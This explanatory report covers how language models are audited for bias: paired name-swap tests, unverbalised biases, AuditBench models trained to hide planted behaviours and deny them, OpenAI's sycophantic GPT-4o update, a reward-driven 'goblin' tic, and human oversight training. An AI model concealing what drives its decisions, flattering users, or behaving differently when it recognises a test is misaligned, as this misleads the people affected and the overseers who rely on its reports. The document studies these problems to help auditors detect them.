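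Language models also write text, and a team has to decide what to measure in it. For example, two paragraphs about applicants may both recommend an interview, but one praises leadership and the other reliability. The team could count such words or have another model rate the paragraphs, then compare the results across groups of applicants. Most language models will explain a decision when asked, but the explanation may leave out whatever changed the decision.

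### Answers that change when nothing has changed

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model makes different decisions about the same case. The model made decisions about 16 invented patients, such as whether to admit them to hospital. The researchers ran each case ten times without changing the patient's description, and compared the runs in pairs. On average, 8.7 per cent of the pairs disagreed. Disagreement was 2.2 per cent on whether to send the patient to intensive care, but 17.9 per cent on whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had given the model no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent.

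So if an auditor changes only the patient's race and 9 per cent of the first model's decisions change, that is about what rerunning the same cases would produce. But it would be just as wrong to conclude that race makes no difference. Suppose a model accepts a CV with probability p under one name and q under another. If the auditor runs each version once, the two decisions differ with probability

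p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)².

The terms 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q) are the rates at which two runs with the same name would give different results. The name's effect adds only the last term, which is the effect squared, so an effect of 10 percentage points adds one percentage point.

If p is 50 per cent and q is 60 per cent, the decisions differ in 50 per cent of pairs, the same rate as for two runs under the first name. An auditor who only counts changed decisions would miss the effect, even though the second name gets ten more interviews per 100 CVs. The direction of the changes reveals it, because 30 per cent of pairs favour the second name and 20 per cent favour the first.

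Bellibatlu and colleagues also tried to reduce the noise. Taking the majority decision from five runs removed 39 per cent of the disagreement, though the confidence interval was wide (18 to 64 per cent). Setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next word, removed all of it for three of four models the researchers ran themselves. A model hosted by an outside company still gave inconsistent decisions. An audit should therefore use the same settings as the live system. Instability is also a fault in itself, because rejected applicants of either sex have a fair complaint if a second run would have given them an interview.

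### Comparing the pairs

Suppose an employer uses a language model to decide whom to interview. An auditor runs a paired test by submitting 1,000 CVs twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's. The decision is the same in 910 pairs. In 60 pairs only the man gets an interview, and in 30 only the woman does.

McNemar's test uses just the 90 pairs in which the decision changed. If the name made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The statistic is the square of the difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

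(60 − 30)²/(60 + 30) = 10.

Chance would produce a value this high in about two out of 1,000 audits (p ≈ 0.002). A woman's name reduces the number of interviews by a net 30 per 1,000 CVs, a gap of 3 percentage points in interview rates.

That is convincing if the auditor tested only names. If names were one of 20 concepts tested, the result still passes the Bonferroni limit of 0.0025. With 100 concepts, the limit is 0.0005 and the result fails, although the model treats women just as badly. The auditor can compensate by using more CVs. With 2,000 pairs and the same proportions, the statistic would be 20 and p would be below 0.00001, low enough even for 100 concepts.

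The result also depends on how the auditor signals the group. If the auditor uses only one name per group, the model may be reacting to something else about that name, such as the social class it suggests. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names with dialect, explicit statements of race and earlier conversation. Names showed little or no average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit statements often did, so an audit that tests only names could miss differences that other signals would reveal. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested that the model favoured Black users and others suggested the opposite, even though the prompts were otherwise identical.

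### What recent name swaps have found

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put 40 names on 12 CVs, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases, and asked the models to score, accept or rank the people described. After correction, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant. Hiring scores were 0.047 points higher for Black applicants on a five-point scale.

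The researchers added artificial gaps to the emergency rankings to find out how small a bias they could have detected. They measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second result was so uncertain that it could have been due to chance. The study is therefore decent evidence against large biases in these tasks, but much weaker evidence against small ones.

Testing was difficult partly because the models could recognise the tests. When the researchers submitted one application under four names, the models always ranked the four as equal. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. A tie is the correct answer for identical applications, so it is weak evidence about bias. When shown such a request again and asked an open-ended question about its purpose, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time, compared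 with only 2 per cent when the applications also differed in quality. Auditors should use applications that differ in quality, and make sure that each group's names appear equally often on strong and weak ones.

That balance is easy to lose. In one part of the study, rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the difference between groups. But the Black names in that sample were on weaker applications, and the effect disappeared when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

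The order of the list mattered about as much as any group difference. Being first on the list moved an applicant up by 0.11 places on average. An employer that lists applicants alphabetically would give some of them a small advantage because of their surnames, which could create a difference between ethnic groups.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, did a similar test on medical advice. In the larger of two studies, they gave 56 cases to 17 models in 24 configurations, varying the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction across the whole panel. The pain scores were close enough to rule out a difference of one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less certain, and in the smaller study a gap of about 20 percentage points was still possible.

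Differences between models were much bigger than any racial gap in the study. A White male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the model and its settings, though differences in the companies and software running the models may explain some of this range. A hospital that switches models could therefore greatly change the treatment of all its patients. Young and Matthews advise auditors to test each configuration in use, to try several names per group, and to report how often answers change when the input and settings stay the same.

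Short test prompts may also make a model look fairer than it is in use. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites research by Karvonen and Marks, who found that telling a model to avoid bias worked on simple hiring prompts but stopped working when they added realistic detail.

### Biases that the model does not mention

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reviewers can check that reasoning for signs of bias. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint planted by researchers had influenced a model's answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In another 11.8 per cent, it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have seen the hint acknowledged in about a third of cases. The influence of ethnicity and gender seems to be harder to spot than that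 of planted hints. According to *Thought Branches*, models' reasoning about job applicants "virtually never" mentions such biases.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated pipeline to find what they call unverbalised biases, meaning factors that shift a model's decisions but that the model rarely gives as a reason. "Bias" here covers any systematic influence, fair or unfair. The pipeline works roughly like this:

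1. Software sorts the applications into ten clusters and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30, without seeing any decisions, and proposes concepts that might influence the outcome.
2. For each concept, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the concept and one that removes or weakens it. Another model rejects concepts whose versions differ in other ways too. This removed 42 per cent of the candidates.
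3. The pipeline drops any concept that the model under test already gives as a reason in more than 30 per cent of its ordinary responses.
4. The model under test decides on both versions of about 200 applications, and then on larger samples. After each round the pipeline runs McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of concepts. It stops early if the evidence is very strong, or if the concept has almost no chance of reaching significance.
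5. Among the pairs in which the decision changed, the pipeline checks how often the model cited the concept. It drops the concept if the figure is above 30 per cent.

The researchers tried this on seven models: two sizes of Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. All are now fairly old.

| Task | Applications | Unmentioned factors that raised the chance of success |
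|---|---|---|
| Job interviews | 1,336 | Being a woman (five models); a name associated with Black people (five); speaking Spanish (one) |
| Loans | 2,500 | Being a woman (five); good English (three); a formal tone (two); minority ethnicity (two); minority religion (one) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | Being a woman (three); minority ethnicity (four) |

The effects were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 points higher when a sentence in the application associated the applicant with a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one and as acceptable in the other. A loan officer who read only one of the explanations would have had no reason to object.

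Every gender bias the pipeline flagged favoured women, and every racial bias favoured the minority group. These results still matter to employers, because discrimination law generally protects men and majority groups too. The test materials might partly explain the direction of the bias, and the hiring task covered only software engineering. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring scores leaned the same way, but the effect wasn't statistically significant after correction. Their study used newer models and only 12 CVs, so comparing the two studies doesn't show whether this kind of bias has shrunk.

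Dropping the biases that a model mentions makes sense for this research but would be a mistake in a compliance audit. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related concept in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. Grok therefore had fewer unverbalised biases, but an applicant can lose a job to a bias whether or not the model mentions it. An employer using this pipeline should also test the concepts that a model mentions.

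To test their pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain applicants and to hide this from its reasoning. The pipeline caught 85 per cent of these biases and, for each one it caught, correctly identified whether the model was favouring or penalising the applicants. It missed the other six because the software that reads the model's reasoning mistook ordinary financial terms for mentions of the bias. When the researchers ran the loan test five times on one model, they found the gender bias every time and the preference for good English four times.

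The first step is a more serious limitation, because the pipeline never tests a concept that nobody proposes. But staff can add their own concepts, such as career breaks or training abroad if complaints mention them, and have the pipeline write the paired applications.

### Can auditors find a behaviour that somebody planted?

In a real audit, nobody knows how many problems the auditor missed. Researchers therefore train a behaviour into a model on purpose and ask an auditor to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models made this way, covering 14 behaviours such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not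 to admit to it. This gives four models per behaviour.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the same kind of exercise with human teams, in which three out of four found the planted objective. An agent can start afresh each time it repeats the test, whereas people already know the answer. This agent questioned every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard because in a real audit someone would have to investigate them all.

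| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Imitation of the model's users, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixed openings for the model's replies, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Results of a standard set of test conversations | 30.9% |
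| Internal changes meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a helper model wrote many different prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. For example, having the tested model imitate users worked well on a model that gave researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback. The model produced imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from other companies. Without a helper, the three techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

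Some tools did well when the researchers checked their output directly, but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. First, agents often didn't use a good tool. They never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, some tools distracted agents. Agents that read the standard test results questioned the model about a third as often as agents with no extra tools, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the results. Third, agents sometimes misread the evidence they had. One model grew more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the test results described this, but agents took it for flattery.

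More capable agents may make better use of the tools. For now, a company buying an auditing tool should ask how often auditors reached the right conclusion with it. A demonstration is much less informative when the vendor already knows the answer and points to the clue in the output.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted biases closer to those an employer or hospital would worry about. They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on multiple-choice medical questions. Some copies learned to diagnose women as having rheumatoid arthritis, some to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some to choose low doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent then examined the 163 copies that had reliably learned their bias. For each copy, the agent saw ten answers, three of them on cases that could trigger the bias, and could then ask its own questions.

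The agent did best on race and worst on age. The models' stated reasoning probably explains much of this. When a model gave a biased answer, it cited race 79 per cent of the time, gender 44 per cent and age only 9 per cent. The agent also did better on models that cited their bias more often.

Effort doesn't explain the difference, because the agent asked the most questions about the age-biased models. It also didn't run short of turns, using an average of 3.4 out of 15. With one age-biased model, a tool meant to increase honesty produced a reply that wrongly mentioned lithium. The agent then spent an entire attempt looking for a bias about bipolar disorder, and it never varied the patient's age in any of its three attempts with that tool. A routine paired test of age, sex and race would be a sensible safeguard, because it works even when the model's reasoning mentions none of them.

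Planted behaviours are useful for comparing auditors and tools and finding out what they miss, but they are a poor guide to how easily an auditor would find a natural bias. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves obvious marks on its internal activity, even when it processes unrelated text. It concludes that such biases are "artificially strong" compared with those from ordinary training on varied data. Wang and colleagues found that some training methods damage a model's general abilities, and that this damage can change how much auditing tools reveal.

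AuditBench could be harder than real life in another respect, because the researchers trained its models to deny their behaviour, and most models with natural biases have had no such training. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. A team that wants to test its own auditors should therefore include some unaltered models. It should also plant biases about as small as those it hopes to catch, since an auditor that finds a 20-point gap may miss one of 3 points.

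### The update that flattered users

OpenAI has described two unintended habits in its models. The first was sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them whether or not they are right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

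OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but the launch process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

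One change in the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users also relied on such ratings, so flattery could improve the model's results. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

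The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April, and everyone had it by the next day. By Sunday, staff monitoring usage and feedback could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the fault affected many people even though it lasted less than a week.

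OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try certain updates early, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

The testers' unease looks justified in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. A company that stopped for every such feeling might release very little. Still, staff could have quickly tested the concern by asking the testers for examples, writing a few hundred prompts in which a user says something false or plans something reckless, and comparing the old and new models' replies. McNemar's test works for this comparison too, with "agreed with the user" as the outcome in place of "offered an interview".

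### The goblins

The other habit was much less serious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures far too often. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of the two words asked them to include both in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases didn't look especially alarming, and the habit kept spreading.

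Staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked for the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI had instructed the Nerdy personality to use playful language, which explained some of this. But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so the researchers suspected the training. For the same training tasks, they compared the model's answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that didn't. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with either word in 76.2 per cent of the data sets.

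That still didn't explain why goblins turned up for users who had never chosen Nerdy. The researchers tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both. The habit had apparently spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it. The company had probably reinforced it by reusing the models' own answers as training material. A search of the training data for GPT-5.5 turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins, and also led the researchers to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

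OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, and employees who tried that model in Codex, the company's coding tool, immediately noticed its references to goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them, which Wired first reported. As Mother Jones quotes it, the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and allows them where they are clearly relevant. The instruction makes the references less frequent but doesn't remove what the model learned, and Codex users can delete it.

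After the safety researcher's warning in November, staff counted the words but did not look for a cause until months later. If they had broken the count down by personality when they first made it, they might have found the Nerdy reward before GPT-5.5 started training.

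## Does training make people better at noticing problems?

Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering update was slightly off but never named the problem, and the staff who counted goblins did not look for the cause until months later. A course could teach people both to recognise a fault and to follow it up. There is plenty of advice on what to teach, and many experiments have measured how people respond when a machine gives them wrong or biased advice. But very few compare people who took a course with people who didn't, so employers have little evidence for deciding whether a course is worth paying for.

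### What courses and guidance teach

A course for a recruiter who oversees the CV tool would probably start with general knowledge, such as how a model trained on past hiring decisions can repeat their faults. The recruiter would then practise on the tool itself, using CVs like the ones she will see at work. She would learn its known failures, such as misreading two-column CVs, and how to interpret its output (a score of 70 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of doing the job well). She would also need to know when to override a score, when to report a suspicion, and to whom.

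Spain's AI supervisory agency covers much of this in its non-binding guidance on human oversight (AESIA, 2025). It recommends training everyone who works with a high-risk system on how its makers designed it, how to use the monitoring screens and how the organisation manages risks, and then assessing them. It also recommends extra attention to training whenever a new version arrives, which is when the trouble with the CV tool began.

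Its most specific suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives some wrong outputs that staff have to spot and correct. For example, an insulin system might propose a dose that doesn't fit the patient's blood values. The mode should work only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in live use could harm someone.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a clinical review, gives similar advice. It recommends that doctors form their own view before looking at the AI's, check systematically for contradictions, and pause when the output conflicts with what they see at the bedside. It also recommends practice with deliberately wrong advice.

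All this is plausible, but AESIA cites no evidence that its recommended training improves oversight. Exercises about insulin are also much easier to write than exercises about fairness, because people can agree on which dose is wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, describes a hypothetical provider whose hiring system keeps every minority group's impact ratio at 0.8 or above. The provider chose this standard itself, and it is unclear whether the employer's overseer has to accept it. If nobody has settled what counts as unfair, a trainer can't mark the overseer's answer right or wrong.

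### More suspicious or more discerning?

Training can make people question more of a model's outputs without making them better at telling which ones are wrong. A test of training therefore needs to measure both the share of wrong outputs that people question (the hit rate) and the share of correct outputs that they question (the false alarm rate).

Suppose a recruiter checks 1,050 scores, of which 50 are wrong.

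| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores she questions | 15 of 50 (30%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Correct scores she questions | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| Share of her doubts that are justified | 23% | 14% |

A course provider could advertise that she now finds two-thirds more errors. To see whether she has become more discerning, psychologists use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

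d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 5 per cent becomes −1.64. Someone who questions outputs at random has a d′ of zero. The recruiter's d′ was 1.12 before the course and 1.04 after it, so she has become more suspicious but no better at telling correct scores from wrong ones. The change may still be worthwhile if a wrong score does serious harm, since she finds ten more errors, though she also makes 100 more needless checks.

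Changing what people see on the screen can make them accept more of an AI's advice, whether it is correct or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in three-quarters of the cases. With one display, participants rejected 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice and 32.2 per cent of the correct advice. With a richer display, they rejected 35.4 and 22.6 per cent. Their ability to tell wrong advice from correct advice, measured by d′, was low with both displays, at about 0.3 with the first and 0.4 with the richer one.

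Experts can do better than this but still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and questioned 10 per cent of the correct assessments, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29 per cent of the errors that were off by two points on the rating scale and 55 per cent of those off by four.

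The experts could also revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They did so in 21 per cent of cases when the AI was wrong and 17 per cent when it was right, so their doubts seem to have had little effect on their final ratings. A course that tests only whether staff recognise an error could miss whether they act on it.

### Trained physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the best-known recent trial, which took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

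The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the model's real recommendations. The other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in then scored the reasoning.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
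| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If these averages cover all six cases and the planted errors did no harm in the other three, physicians lost about twice as much on the flawed cases as the averages suggest.

The trial shows that physicians can still be misled after 20 hours of training, but it had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, in which case the course roughly halved the loss, or they might have lost the same 14. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation, because all 60 of its participants had also taken AI training.

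Another possible objection is that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. The physicians might have done just as badly with wrong advice from a colleague. If so, the result is not specifically about automation. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* summarises an experiment that gives this objection some support. Physicians read X-rays with advice that they were told came from either an AI or a human. All the groups were susceptible to wrong advice, whichever source the researchers named.

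The objection doesn't make the result less worrying, because the patient is harmed either way, but it does affect what a course should teach. If people tend to accept whatever they are told, lectures on how language models work may not help much, and the habit of reaching their own diagnosis first may help more. According to the same summary, physicians often ask a colleague only after reviewing the case themselves, and then discuss it.

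Short courses for beginners have the same problem. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then practised with a chatbot. The students did not reliably tell when the chatbot's influence helped them and when it did harm.

### Warnings at the moment of decision

In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the damage by changing what physicians saw. The 72 participants again had six cases, three with planted errors, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. According to the trial's DecenTrialz registry entry, physicians needed at least ten hours of training to take part.

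Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated that rating by averaging results from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is one of the few remedies supported by a randomised trial, although the true benefit could be small. The trial also can't show whether the benchmark figure or the colours produced the benefit, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. The colours seem the more likely cause, since physicians could use them to see which recommendations to doubt. If so, the trial mainly shows the value of a second opinion from other models, and the physicians may be no better at noticing errors without the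 colours.

Checking a model's decision against other models also fails when they share its fault. In the hiring tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, five of seven models favoured women, so a traffic light built from three such models might well show green for a biased decision.

### Does experience protect people?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

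| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well, so an employer would see little reason to prefer the experts from their routine work. Experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. The suggestions were probably wrong much more often than those of a product a hospital would buy. This could have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, so the experiment may understate the problem.

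*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared trained tutors with people recruited online. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors also answered wrongly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the others. When the AI gave only its reasoning, the groups did not differ significantly. Some of these errors would have happened without any AI, but participants who saw no AI suggestions did better on the same questions.

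Neither study randomly assigned people to gain experience, so tutors and senior radiologists may differ from the others in ability or confidence as well as in training. An employer therefore can't use the figures to estimate how much a course would help.

### Practice with planted failures

The experiment that comes closest to testing a training course is much older and involved ordinary automation. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

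The students first spent four hours learning to find faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the experimenter warned them all that it could fail. For half the students, it worked perfectly during practice. For the others, it failed to report two of the ten faults, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had found faults. The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

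| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault it missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice with missed faults therefore made a large difference, while a warning did little. The students who had practised also looked up more readings during quiet periods, about 19 a minute compared with 14. The other group had caught up by the second missed fault, apparently because they had learned the same lesson from one real failure. Practice with feedback can teach that lesson to a recruiter, who may never learn it at work because nobody tells her which good applicants the tool dropped.

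But the benefit did not carry over to a different kind of error. Students who had learned that the aid could stay silent were just as likely as the rest to believe its wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey's group in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them check more when the aid was silent. Practice on misread CVs might therefore not make the recruiter wonder who is missing from the shortlist, so a course would need exercises for each kind of failure.

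Checking more also wasn't always enough. Students who noticed the diagnosis was wrong had looked up 89 per cent of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who accepted it had looked up 49 per cent. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at all the readings that proved it wrong. These students needed help interpreting what they saw, which telling them to check more carefully would not have provided.

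The experiment included only 23 students after one was excluded, so each student accounts for eight or nine percentage points of their group's result. It also tested them right after practice, and the effect may fade over months when the system works well. A larger trial with working staff and a delayed test would be useful.

Two years later, a review by Manzey and Raja Parasuraman, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, stated that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the earlier finding, because training can reduce the bias without preventing it, and 18 per cent of the students who had practised still overlooked each missed fault. Older studies of flight automation also had mixed results. The bias persisted despite explicit training to verify what the automation did, but training focused on the bias itself reduced the number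 of problems that students overlooked.

Studies of newer AI literacy courses mostly measure something other than the ability to notice problems. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) randomly assigned some of its 313 American participants, all adults, to an exercise in which they played the part of a language model in training. They later rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 for the control group. This is a proper comparison of people with and without training, but the scores are participants' ratings of their own abilities. People who feel more knowledgeable might check an AI's output more carefully, or they might be more confident that they would notice a mistake without checking.

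### Do people resist biased advice?

A biased hiring recommendation can look reasonable, unlike a wrong diagnosis, which contradicts the facts of the case. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals respond to biased advice. In its experiment, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with help from either an ordinary AI that discriminated or one that its developers had made fairer.

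EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals were just as likely to follow an ordinary AI as a fairer one. Their oversight did not stop the ordinary AI from discriminating. Correcting the model reduced gender bias in the final decisions, which human review had not done, but it did not reduce bias against people of other nationalities.

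In interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A course on recognising bias would not resolve that conflict, because a recruiter may recognise a biased recommendation and still think her employer wants her to follow it. EU Policy Lab recommends training, rules for overriding the AI, and giving decision-makers data on their own record, but the experiment tested none of these.

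In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied racial bias with 528 people in the United States. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable and was included to check that participants were paying attention. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control the bias.

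Participants who received no AI advice, or balanced advice, showed no significant racial preference. The estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates was 90 per cent when the AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, and 9 per cent when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices showed almost exactly the same bias. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor were often influenced by them.

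These participants had little reason to disagree with the AI. The candidates were equally good, so accepting a recommendation saved time without lowering the quality of their choice. Each person saw only one task with extreme bias and one with moderate bias, and the researchers had not told them that the study was about race. No single choice was clearly wrong, and the discrimination became visible only when the researchers added up hundreds of choices.

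The study also tested something like a very short bias course by having some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and the rest take it afterwards. Employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. This one measured how quickly people sorted words and pictures into categories, to see whether they associated white people with high status.

Taking the test first shifted choices by about 13 percentage points towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. For example, people chose Black candidates more often for well-paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between specific conditions was. Because the pattern concerned the type of job, it doesn't show that people who took the test first were better at resisting biased advice. For Asian candidates, the shift came from people choosing them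 less often for low-paid jobs, which is not a result employers would want from bias training.

Showing people the model's bias while they decide may help a little. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts decided whether to grant parole. Candidates of each race and sex had the same set of criminal histories, so any difference in how the groups were treated came from the participants or the AI. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a graphic showing how ethnically biased the model was.

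People showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias in their decisions when they saw the graphics than when they decided alone. But these decisions were only marginally fairer than those made with recommendations and no graphics. Much of the improvement may have come from the recommendations, which were balanced by design. The bias figures in the graphics were randomly generated, so the study shows how people react to a warning about bias, not whether they can correct advice from a model that is actually biased.

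### Spotting a pattern across many cases

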